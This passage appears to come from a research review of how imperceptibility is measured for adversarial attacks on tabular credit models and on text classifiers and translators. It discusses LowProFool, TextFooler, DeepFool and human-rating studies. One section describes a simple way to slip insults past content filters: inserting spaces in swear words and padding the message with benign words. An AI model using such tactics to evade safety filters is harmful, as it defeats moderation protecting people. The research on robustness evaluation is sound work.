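| German Credit | 94% / 100% | 0.344 / 0.210 | 0.039 / 0.076 |
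| Credit card default | 86% / 100% | 0.061 / 0.023 | 0.002 / 0.005 |
| Australian Credit | 97% / 100% | 0.710 / 0.500 | 0.210 / 0.263 |
| Lending Club | 94% / 100% | 0.124 / 0.107 | 0.014 / 0.024 |

LowProFool makes larger changes but puts them in columns with lower weights. This is expected because the attack minimises the same weighted size used to evaluate it. On Australian Credit, even the weighted change was almost four times the distance from an applicant to the most similar other applicant in the data.

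Whether an expert would miss the changes depends on the weights, which Ballet and colleagues based on the strength of each column's correlation with the label, not on expert judgment. They chose this measure for its simplicity, but correlation only captures straight-line relationships. If very short and very long loans were both risky, the loan term could have a correlation near zero and still be the first thing a loan officer checked. An unusual value in an unimportant column can also expose the attack. An application that lists 40 pets would attract attention even if the number of pets barely helps predict repayment.

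A later paper, *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021), reuses the substitute. It gives different columns different limits, takes its German Credit setup from LowProFool, and describes the correlations as representing expert knowledge.

### What a change costs and what it earns

Kireev and colleagues limit attackers by cost instead of similarity, so they put a price on each change. For online payments, they assume that changing the device type costs $0.10 and changing the email address costs $0.20. For loan applications, they assume that temporarily transferring a car to the applicant costs $100, and that forging a document or permanently changing personal status costs $1,000.

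They count the amount of the payment or loan as the attacker's gain. An attack then makes financial sense if

gain − cost > 0

Changing both the device and the email address costs a thief $0.30, so almost any payment justifies the expense. A loan applicant would not spend $1,000 on forged papers to get an $800 loan.

This question is more useful to a bank than how far the columns have moved, but the answers depend on accurate prices, and Kireev and colleagues explicitly present several of theirs as examples. Treating the whole loan as a gain also fits a fraudster who will never repay it. An applicant who exaggerates her income but intends to repay gains much less, so the calculation would overstate how much she is willing to spend.

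The cost of changing a credit score from an outside agency is even harder to estimate. An applicant can raise a score by "piggybacking", which means joining the account of someone with a good credit history. Kireev and colleagues assume that this halves the distance to a perfect score of 1, so 0.4 becomes 0.7 and 0.8 becomes 0.9. They acknowledge that the model isn't fully realistic, because outsiders don't know how the agencies calculate their scores.

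### One application, several rankings

The largest of the three changes to the German Credit application depends on the measure. In the table, the weighted size is each scaled change multiplied by the column's absolute correlation with the label, which is about 0.15 for the amount, 0.21 for the term and 0.09 for age. The costs use the assumptions of Kireev and colleagues.

| Change | Scaled size | Standard deviations | Weighted size | Cost to the applicant |
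|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount, 2,384 to 4,606 marks | 0.122 | 0.79 | 0.019 | None |
| Term, 24 to 31.3 months | 0.107 | 0.61 | 0.023 | None |
| Age, 64 to 58.6 | 0.096 | 0.47 | 0.009 | About $1,000 for forged papers |

The amount changes most when measured by scaled size, the term when measured by weighted size, and age when measured by cost. Attacks that minimise different measures will therefore tend to make different changes. Under the cost measure, the larger loan is not a burden on the attacker, because it is what he hopes to gain.

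No column in the table measures the risk of default. The correlations come closest because they involve the label, but they describe a pattern across 1,000 applicants and can't show whether this borrower would repay the larger loan.

### Distance from ordinary records

All the measures so far compare the altered record with the original. A loan officer who receives a forged application usually doesn't have the original, and can only judge whether the application looks ordinary. A measure of plausibility should therefore compare the altered record with the rest of the data.

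The usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how columns vary together:

D(x′) = √((x′ − μ)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x′ − μ))

Here μ is the average record and V is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each column varies and how closely each pair moves together. Researchers often replace μ with the original record x, which gives the size of the change relative to the patterns in the data.

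In German Credit, larger loans tend to have longer terms, with a correlation of about 0.62. If the amount and the term change by a and b standard deviations, the squared distance for these two columns is

D² = (a² − 2 · 0.62 · ab + b²) / (1 − 0.62²)

| Change | Scaled distance (L2) | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Amount rises by 2,222 marks | 0.12 | 1.0 |
| Amount rises and term lengthens by 7.3 months | 0.16 | 0.8 |
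| Amount rises and term shortens by 7.3 months | 0.16 | 1.6 |

Changing a loan's amount and term together, in the direction they usually vary, gives a smaller Mahalanobis distance than changing the amount alone. This makes sense as a measure of plausibility, because a larger loan over a longer term is an ordinary application. But a small distance doesn't ensure that the correct label stays the same, because the measure favours changes that turn one ordinary kind of loan into another, and the two kinds may carry different risks.

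The distance captures only straight-line relationships, and a rare but real applicant can be far from the average. If the data has a separate column of zeros and ones for every category, the columns for each question always add up to 1. The covariance matrix then has no inverse, so researchers have to drop one column per question or use a substitute for the inverse.

He and colleagues define an outlier as a record whose squared distance from the average record exceeds a statistical cut-off, but their formula for the share of outliers uses the distance from the original record instead. With 30 columns, the cut-off at the 5% level is about 44. The squared distance from a real record to the average record is 30 on average, while the squared distance between two randomly chosen real records averages 60. Their formula would therefore usually count a real record as an outlier if it replaced another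 real record.

### Seven properties of an imperceptible change

In an earlier study, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, combined most of these ideas in a list of seven properties:

| Property | What it measures or requires |
|---|---|
| Proximity | Distance from the original record |
| Sparsity | Number of altered columns |
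| Deviation | Mahalanobis distance |
| Sensitivity | Sum of the changes, each divided by its column's standard deviation |
| Immutability | Columns such as race and sex stay the same |
| Feasibility | Each value stays within a realistic range |
| Interdependency | Related columns still agree |

The first four items on the list are numbers, and the other three require knowledge of the field. The list mixes plausibility with validity and attacker capability, and it doesn't require the true label to stay the same.

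They tested five attacks on three kinds of model and five datasets. The table shows the results for a neural network on German Credit. FGSM changes every number in a single step, and PGD repeats smaller steps. DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack look for the smallest change that alters the model's prediction. The table leaves out the fifth attack, LowProFool, because the team used it only on datasets without categorical columns.

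| Attack | Success rate | Columns changed | Scaled distance (L2) | Largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 4.4 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| PGD | 78.7% | 4.3 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 62.0% | 4.7 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| DeepFool | 80.7% | 6.0 | 1.13 | 0.42 |

DeepFool's success rate, near 80%, is almost the maximum possible against this network. The network classified 79% of the unaltered test records correctly, so an attack that reversed every answer would make it wrong on only those records, because its original mistakes would become correct answers. DeepFool therefore reversed nearly all the answers, but it also changed the most columns and moved the records furthest from the originals. He et al. conclude that attacks without a fixed cap on the size of the change are generally harder to notice, but DeepFool's results on this dataset contradict that.

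The published deviation figures need more caution, because the study reports an average Mahalanobis distance of 0.17 for FGSM on this network when it should be at least 0.6. The distance can't be smaller than the change in any single column divided by that column's standard deviation. FGSM changes at least one column by 0.30, and a column that runs from 0 to 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. Using the covariance matrix without inverting it would give values of about 0.17, but it would also give the most weight to changes in widely spread columns, which is the opposite of what the measure should do.

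Individual cases are easier to interpret. In one from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, DeepFool turned an 80-year-old man with no earlier offences into an 18-year-old with 38. It also changed his race but left his age group as "greater than 45", so the record contradicts itself. No one would mistake it for the original. The model's prediction rose from medium-low risk to high risk, which seems reasonable for someone with 38 offences.

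On Adult, a dataset about income, DeepFool changed race in 10% and marital status in 17% of the records it altered to mislead the neural network. The other three attacks never changed these columns. He and colleagues explain that this was unintentional, because those attacks couldn't move a value from one category to another. A mask that freezes such columns, like the one in FraudBench, would make the restriction deliberate.

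LowProFool did badly at its own task on a diabetes dataset. It made large changes to blood glucose and body mass index (BMI), which had the most influence on the model's prediction and which a doctor would look at first. In one case, it raised glucose from 74 to 199 and BMI from 29.7 to 67.1. In another, it ended on the same two values, which are the highest in the dataset and so the furthest its bounds allow. Its penalty, like the one in CPGD, discourages such changes but does not rule them out.

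He et al. call a BMI of 67.1 unrealistic, but a patient in the dataset had that BMI. They judged feasibility partly from medical reference ranges, which often describe healthy people, but a model for detecting diabetes has to handle patients outside those ranges. The altered record's glucose level is a more serious problem. It is one unit below the threshold for diabetes, so the new prediction may be right.

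### Combining the measures into one score

For *TabAttackBench*, He and colleagues compared five attacks on 11 datasets, which did not include German Credit. They combined distance, the share of columns changed, the share of outliers and sensitivity into a single score, after converting each to a scale from 0 to 1. On all four scales, lower means harder to notice. The score is their harmonic mean:

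score = 4 / (1/distance + 1/columns + 1/outliers + 1/sensitivity)

The harmonic mean that He and colleagues use to combine their measures gives little weight to a poor result on one measure, although they chose it so that such a result would have a noticeable effect. A harmonic mean stays close to its smallest value, and here the smallest value is the best one. Suppose an attack scores 0.05 for distance and 0.9 for everything else, so that it changes nine columns in ten and 90% of its records are outliers. Its combined score is 0.17. This attack would pass as imperceptible, because the benchmark's threshold is 0.181, the lowest score that random noise achieved.

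By this score, DeepFool best balances success and concealment. The three capped attacks (FGSM, PGD and a related one) succeed often but make noticeable changes, while the attack by Carlini and Wagner is hard to notice but often fails. The separate measures are more informative than the score. On Adult, nearly all the records altered by the capped attacks were outliers, compared with 20% to 46% for DeepFool and 14% to 34% for Carlini and Wagner. On a breast cancer dataset, even DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack produced 67% to 93% outliers, so an attack that stays close to ordinary records on one dataset may not on another.

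### Learning the limit from data

A covariance matrix is a simple learned description of a dataset. A generative model, which learns to produce new records like the existing ones, can also capture curved relationships and combinations of several columns. He et al. describe attacks that use such models to keep altered records statistically similar to real ones. The attacker searches only among records the model can produce, or rejects any record that is much less likely than the original under the model.

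Such a limit can prevent obvious mismatches, but a likely record can still be invalid. Like the mined rules, a generative model may accept a slightly wrong instalment because it has learned roughly how instalments rise with loan size, not the exact formula. It may also reject a rare but real applicant. Written rules handle both cases better, provided someone knows them.

An attack also has to respect the direction of a relationship. In the COMPAS example, age determines age group, so an attack that changes the age has to update the group. A covariance matrix treats the two columns alike, so it can show that they no longer match but not which one depends on the other. A model that learns which columns depend on which could update the dependent columns after each change. If it learned a direction wrongly, it would introduce that error into every record it altered, as a wrong equation does in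 a repair operator.

As with mined rules, a learned model should not be the only check on records it helped to create, because any mistake in the model affects both the search and the check. A second model trained on other records would be a better check, although it could still make the same errors as the first if both sets of training records came from the same incomplete dataset.

Known rules that the attack didn't use provide a more independent test. Synthetic data goes further, because the researcher writes the program that generates the records and so knows every dependency in advance. If the program also generates the label, she can calculate the new label after each change. This tests whether the method recovers relationships correctly under known conditions, but not whether real borrowers behave like the program.

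### Asking the people who read the records

Much of this work relies on an imagined expert who would notice some changes and overlook others, but none of these studies showed altered loan applications to loan officers. Ballet and colleagues used correlations in place of an expert's judgement, and He and colleagues used reference ranges and common knowledge. Melo and colleagues did interview experts on payment fraud, but they asked what each change would cost a fraudster, not whether the altered payments looked genuine.

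In a simple experiment, researchers could mix altered applications with untouched ones and ask loan officers which they would investigate. The officers should see each application by itself, as they would at work, because almost any change is visible next to the original. The results could show which of the measures, if any, predicts what officers notice.

Officers could also say whether they would still make the same lending decision. How well their answer establishes the true label depends on what the label means. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* describes the German Credit labels as applications the bank accepted or rejected, and an experienced officer could make that decision again for an altered record. *TabAttackBench* says the labels record whether the borrower defaulted. In that case, the officer can only estimate the risk of default if the bank lent 4,606 marks to someone who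 asked for 2,384.

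## Text: testing on readers whether meaning survived

Several teams have shown altered texts to readers, though nobody asked loan officers about altered applications. Text suits this test because most people can do the checking. Whether a film review is positive or negative depends on what its readers understand, so an ordinary reader can serve as the oracle. Words also have synonyms, which the items in a shop's catalogue lack.

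However, a reader who can compare the two versions of a text will notice almost any change. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give the example of a review that tells people to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. Changing "film" to "films" switched a classifier's answer from negative to positive. The extra letter is visible, but the review is still negative, so the classifier is wrong. Most text attacks therefore try to preserve the meaning rather than make the change invisible.

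### Automatic limits on swapping words

The usual attack replaces one word after another until the model changes its answer. Asking people about every version would be too slow and expensive, as *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) points out, so researchers use measures that a program can compute. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), a benchmark for defences, still writes the condition in the same form as a norm limit:

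G(x, x̃) ≤ ε

Here x is the original text, x̃ is the altered one, and G is a computed stand-in for how much a reader would notice. Four kinds of limit are common, and attacks often combine them:

| Limit | What the program checks | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words changed | Altered words as a share of all words | "Good" replaced by "bad" in a long review |
| Word similarity | Cosine similarity between the vectors of the old and new word | An opposite with a nearby vector |
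| Sentence similarity | Cosine similarity between the vectors of the two texts | One reversed word among many unchanged ones |
| Grammar | Errors found by a rule-based checker, or a change in the part of speech | Any grammatical sentence, whatever it means |

TextFooler, a widely used attack, ranks the words by their influence on the model's answer and replaces them with words whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. For vectors u and v of length 1, with an angle θ between them,

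‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

Morris and colleagues use this identity to show that a minimum cosine similarity is equivalent to a maximum straight-line distance. A minimum similarity of 0.5 allows a distance of up to 1, and a minimum of 0.9 allows up to about 0.45. The word limit is therefore an L2 limit on learned vectors rather than on the text.

### One word that reverses a sentence

One of the reviews that Morris and colleagues attacked calls a film "a ho-hum affair, always watchable yet hardly memorable". TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just". The swap changed one word in eight, left the sentence grammatical and satisfied both similarity limits, but it reversed the meaning from not memorable to memorable. The classifier went from 84% confidence that the review was negative to 99.8% confidence that it was positive.

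A likely reason is that "just" can also mean "barely", which is close to "hardly", and a single vector represents all the senses of a word. The review as a whole may not have become positive, because "a ho-hum affair" still criticises the film, so the classifier may be wrong about the label even though the attack reversed the phrase's meaning.

The same limits let TextFooler replace "beautifully" with "terribly" and "impossible" with "conceivable" in other reviews. Programs usually learn a word's vector from the words around it, and opposites tend to appear in similar contexts. For example, both "beautifully" and "terribly" can describe how an actor performs. TextFooler uses vectors that researchers adjusted to push opposites apart, but some pairs evidently remain close enough to meet the limits.

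Comparing whole sentences does not reliably catch these reversals. If a program represents a 20-word review as the average of its word vectors, replacing one word moves that average by only a twentieth of the distance between the old and new words' vectors. Real sentence encoders are more sophisticated, but they also summarise the changed word together with many unchanged ones.

### Rating meaning in translation attacks

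Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, studied attacks on programs that translate French, German and Czech into English. They objected that earlier work mostly measured the damage to the translation without checking whether the altered source sentence kept its meaning. If an attacker changes "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly", a good translation should change too, but it would be scored as damaged when compared with the old reference translation.

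Their test therefore measures both sides. Let s be a similarity score from 0 to 1. The source similarity compares the original sentence with the altered one. The relative loss in the translation is

loss = (s_before − s_after) / s_before

where s_before and s_after compare the translations before and after the attack with the reference. If the translation does not get worse, the loss is zero. An attack succeeds if source similarity plus loss exceeds 1, which means that it damaged the translation more than the source.

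Michel and colleagues compared three ways of choosing up to three replacement words. The first allowed any word, the second allowed only the ten words with the nearest vectors, and the third swapped letters within a word to misspell it. The table shows the results for a recurrent network translating from French. Scores are on a scale from 0 to 100, so success requires a sum above 100.

| Permitted replacement | Source similarity | Loss in translation | Sum |
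|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 74.3 | 25.6 | 99.9 |
| Ten nearest words | 77.6 | 15.2 | 92.8 |
| Swapped letters | 86.6 | 23.6 | 110.2 |

Words with nearby vectors were not always sensible replacements. In "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"), the nearest-word attack replaced "why" with "interrogate". A French reader can easily recover the original from the misspelling "Puorquoi", even though it looks worse.

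To choose the similarity score, the team asked French and English speakers, "How would you rate the similarity between the meaning of these two sentences?" The scale ran from 0 (completely different or meaningless) to 5 (equal meaning in two well-formed sentences). Two people rated each pair, and a third settled any disagreement. The raters scored 900 French pairs (300 for each kind of attack) and 1,200 English pairs.

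Of the three automatic scores tested, chrF, which compares short runs of characters, agreed best with readers' ratings. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.586 in French and 0.497 in English, compared with 0.415 and 0.357 for BLEU, the usual score for translations. chrF is still not a good substitute for a reader, and it may favour misspellings because they leave most characters in place. The nearest-word attack preserved Czech and German sources better than swapping letters did, as measured by METEOR, a score that recognises synonyms.

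Michel and colleagues report that 90% of the French pairs rated 4 or 5 had a chrF above 78. A cut-off at 78 would therefore keep most good pairs, but it would not necessarily exclude the bad ones, because a pair that differs only in a reversed word can also have a high chrF.

Preserving meaning also mattered for training. When the French translation model trained only on sentences with unrestricted replacements, its chrF on ordinary sentences fell from 55.7 to 53.4. When it trained on sentences with swapped letters instead, its chrF was 55.6, and the loss under the letter-swapping attack fell from 23.6 to 15.7. Unrestricted replacements often change a sentence so that its paired translation is no longer correct, and the model then learns from the incorrect pair.

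### Setting the limits by what readers accept

Morris and colleagues tested what happens when readers set the limits. They started with successful attacks on classifiers of film and business reviews, and showed people the original and altered texts side by side with the differences highlighted. For each pair, ten people rated their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

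Morris and colleagues chose this wording because they found that people tend to call two texts similar if they share many words, even when the meanings differ. They required an average rating of at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28, and GeneticAttack, an evolutionary search, averaged 2.70.

They then used readers' answers to tighten the limits. After one group judged whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, the team raised the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9. After another group judged whole passages produced at sentence similarities from 0.95 to 0.99, the team set the minimum sentence similarity to 0.98. The new version also rejects any substitution that adds an error flagged by LanguageTool, a rule-based grammar checker.

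| Measure | IMDB (films) | Yelp (businesses) | Rotten Tomatoes (films) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, original limits | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning rating, strict limits | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Attack success, original limits | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Attack success, strict limits | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Strict limits without word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |
| Strict limits without sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |

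The success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points on every dataset. Most of the fall came from the word limit. Removing the grammar check raised success by only about one point or less.

Morris and colleagues conclude that the models are fairly robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. The results support this for substitutions within the strict limits, but those limits may also exclude many good synonyms and all substantial paraphrases. Individual texts can also have a changed meaning even when the average rating is 4, and on Yelp the average was slightly below 4.

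Looser limits can also make an attack's search method look more effective than it is. TextFooler had reported higher success rates than GeneticAttack. When Morris and colleagues tested both searches under the same strict limits, GeneticAttack's succeeded 12.0% of the time and TextFooler's 10.6%, although GeneticAttack's needed far more queries to the model.

### What 378 readers noticed

Readers of a real message see only one version, so they cannot compare meanings. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested nine word-substitution attacks with 378 adults, both with and without the original text for comparison. All the texts were reviews of at most 50 words.

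Each participant first read five altered texts mixed with five unrelated originals. They labeled each one positive or negative, judged its grammar, rated how clear its meaning was, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. If they suspected a computer, they marked the words that seemed changed. For four other altered texts, they learned how many words had changed and tried to find them. Finally, they saw those four texts beside the originals, judged whether the changes had introduced grammar errors, and rated from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes") whether the changes had preserved the meaning.

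| Texts | Correct label | Suspected of alteration | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | |
| All altered texts | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |

Dyrmishi and colleagues infer that readers would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class. But readers also disagreed with the published label for 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points of the disagreement.

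Readers' labels matched the original least often for BAE and CLARE, at rates close to guessing. Both attacks use a language model to suggest words that fit a gap, and "good" and "bad" fit equally well in "the film was ___". Their texts aroused suspicion less often than average, so checking only whether the writing seems natural would favour two of the attacks that most often changed the label readers gave.

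The number of altered words had no measurable effect on whether readers chose the correct label, but texts with more changes seemed less natural and so raised more suspicion. Capping the share of words changed therefore helps keep a text plausible but does little to preserve its true label, although researchers often use a cap for both purposes.

The findings on grammar are harder to trust. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers saw fewer errors in more heavily altered texts, and that texts with errors seemed more human. They also report that CLARE had the most errors when readers saw only the altered text but the fewest new ones when readers also saw the original, and that another attack showed the opposite pattern. A coding mistake would explain these results. The questionnaire asked whether the text respected grammar rules, so "yes" meant no errors, but the analysis seems to count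 "yes" as an error.

The question about new errors does not have this problem. Readers reported new errors in 40.6% of the altered texts, but LanguageTool found any errors in only 17.7%. An altered text can therefore pass an automatic grammar check and still contain errors that readers notice.

### The same meaning but a different answer

Readers labelled altered texts from TextFooler and Kuleshov almost as accurately as the originals, but gave them low ratings for preserved meaning. A review can lose much of its content and still be clearly negative, so preserving the meaning and preserving the label need separate tests. Such a text is a fair test for a classifier that only has to recognise praise or criticism, but not for a translator.

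A word substitution can also preserve meaning but change the correct answer. Morris and colleagues describe the task of classifying passages as Modern or Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" in a question keeps its meaning but can make Early Modern the correct answer. A model that then changes its prediction may be right, even if every reader agrees that the two passages mean the same thing.

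Whether readers can serve as the oracle also depends on the task. They can judge whether a message is insulting, but they cannot tell from a product review whether its author bought the product. That label depends on a fact outside the text, so no rewording can change it, just as editing a payment's record cannot change whether the payment was fraudulent.

### Whether the change has to go unnoticed

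In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue that people who attack real filters don't need subtle changes. Someone posting an insult wants it to get past the filter and still make sense to readers. He can put a space inside a swear word and add "peace peace peace" at the end, and readers will still get the message. Chen and colleagues therefore put fooling the filter, preserving the harmful meaning and using few queries ahead of keeping the changes small and the text well written.

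They tested a simple attack of this kind, called ROCKET, against word-substitution attacks that had access only to the filter's decisions. On one set of offensive messages, ROCKET got 72.4% past the filter with an average of 18.5 queries. BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to choose replacements, got 56.8% past with 139 queries. Human judges then scored, out of 2, how well altered toxic messages kept their harmful meaning. ROCKET scored 1.98, TextFooler 0.87 and BERT-Attack 0.35. Many of BERT-Attack's successes may therefore be messages that the filter was right to let through.

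Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news work better if they look natural. Their crude attack also did badly on those tasks, with success rates of 1.1% and 6.5% on two spam collections and 7.2% and 4.4% on two collections of unreliable news. The argument is strongest for insults, where recipients will understand a clumsy message and the sender does not care how it looks.

In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (*Computational Linguistics*, 2025), Tonni, Faustini and Dras argue the other side. A fake review has to get past a filter and also convince customers, and a phishing email has to fool its recipient. These readers never see an original, so the text does not need to resemble one closely, but it must not make them suspicious.

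Tonni and colleagues collected about 3,000 ratings of film reviews, on a scale from 1 (very confident that a person wrote the review and it was unaltered) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Original reviews averaged 2.05 and altered ones 2.42. Of the four attacks tested, BAE aroused the most suspicion, averaging 2.68, although it had aroused less than TextFooler in the larger survey. Here TextFooler averaged 2.24, and an attack that introduces typing errors averaged 2.55.

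Readers gave a suspicion rating of 4 or 5 to 27% of the altered reviews and 17% of the originals, a much smaller gap than Dyrmishi and colleagues found. When Tonni and colleagues count every rating above 1 as suspicion, the figure for altered reviews rises to 71%, closer to the earlier 60%, but 61% of the originals also count as suspicious. People seem much more willing to say a computer was involved when they must choose between two answers than when they can express doubt.

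Eleven automatic scores of similarity to the original were almost uncorrelated with readers' ratings of suspicion, with correlations ranging from −0.138 to 0.023.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because they assume different attackers. A test of an insult filter can allow visible damage to the text, while a test of a phishing filter should limit how suspicious the text looks. Both tests still have to check that the message keeps its harmful meaning.

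### Language models as judges

The sentence encoders in these attacks are already language models that estimate whether two texts mean the same thing. Morris and colleagues cite how closely such models match human similarity ratings on a standard set of sentence pairs. TextFooler's encoder reached a correlation of 0.782, and a version of BERT trained for the task reached 0.865. But TextFooler's altered texts passed its encoder's similarity check and still averaged only 3.28 for preserved meaning.

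A judge that does well on ordinary pairs can do much worse during an attack, because the attack searches for the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 1% of the substitutions that change the meaning. If its errors are independent, an attack that tries 200 of them has about an 87% chance of finding one that passes. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) therefore proposes attacking the limits to see how easily they fail. The risk grows if the judge's score also guides the search. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), which reprints the translation study, notes that later researchers used the study's evaluation scores as rewards for programs that generate attacks.

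Larger language models can read both texts and explain their judgments. Tonni and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which ChatGPT preferred human-written texts to adversarial ones when judging fluency and preserved meaning. In their own study, they gave GPT-4 one review at a time and asked it to rate how suspicious the review was. GPT-4 gave the lowest score to an altered review in which "plaintive" had replaced "evocative" and "melodious" had replaced "hypnotic", but gave a 4 to a genuine review that predicted viewers would be "yawning with admiration", because people do not usually yawn at what they admire.

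GPT-4 failed to flag a fluent change in one case and flagged a joke as tampering in the other. Tonni and colleagues conclude that it was better at detecting attacks than at predicting how suspicious people would be. Its scores do not show how well it could judge whether two texts mean the same thing, because it was not given the original. Results from a 2023 model are also a poor guide to what current models can do.

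Researchers could test that ability by giving a model the same pairs and statement that Morris and colleagues gave their readers. The pairs should include many reversals such as "hardly" and "just", because high average agreement could hide frequent mistakes on them.
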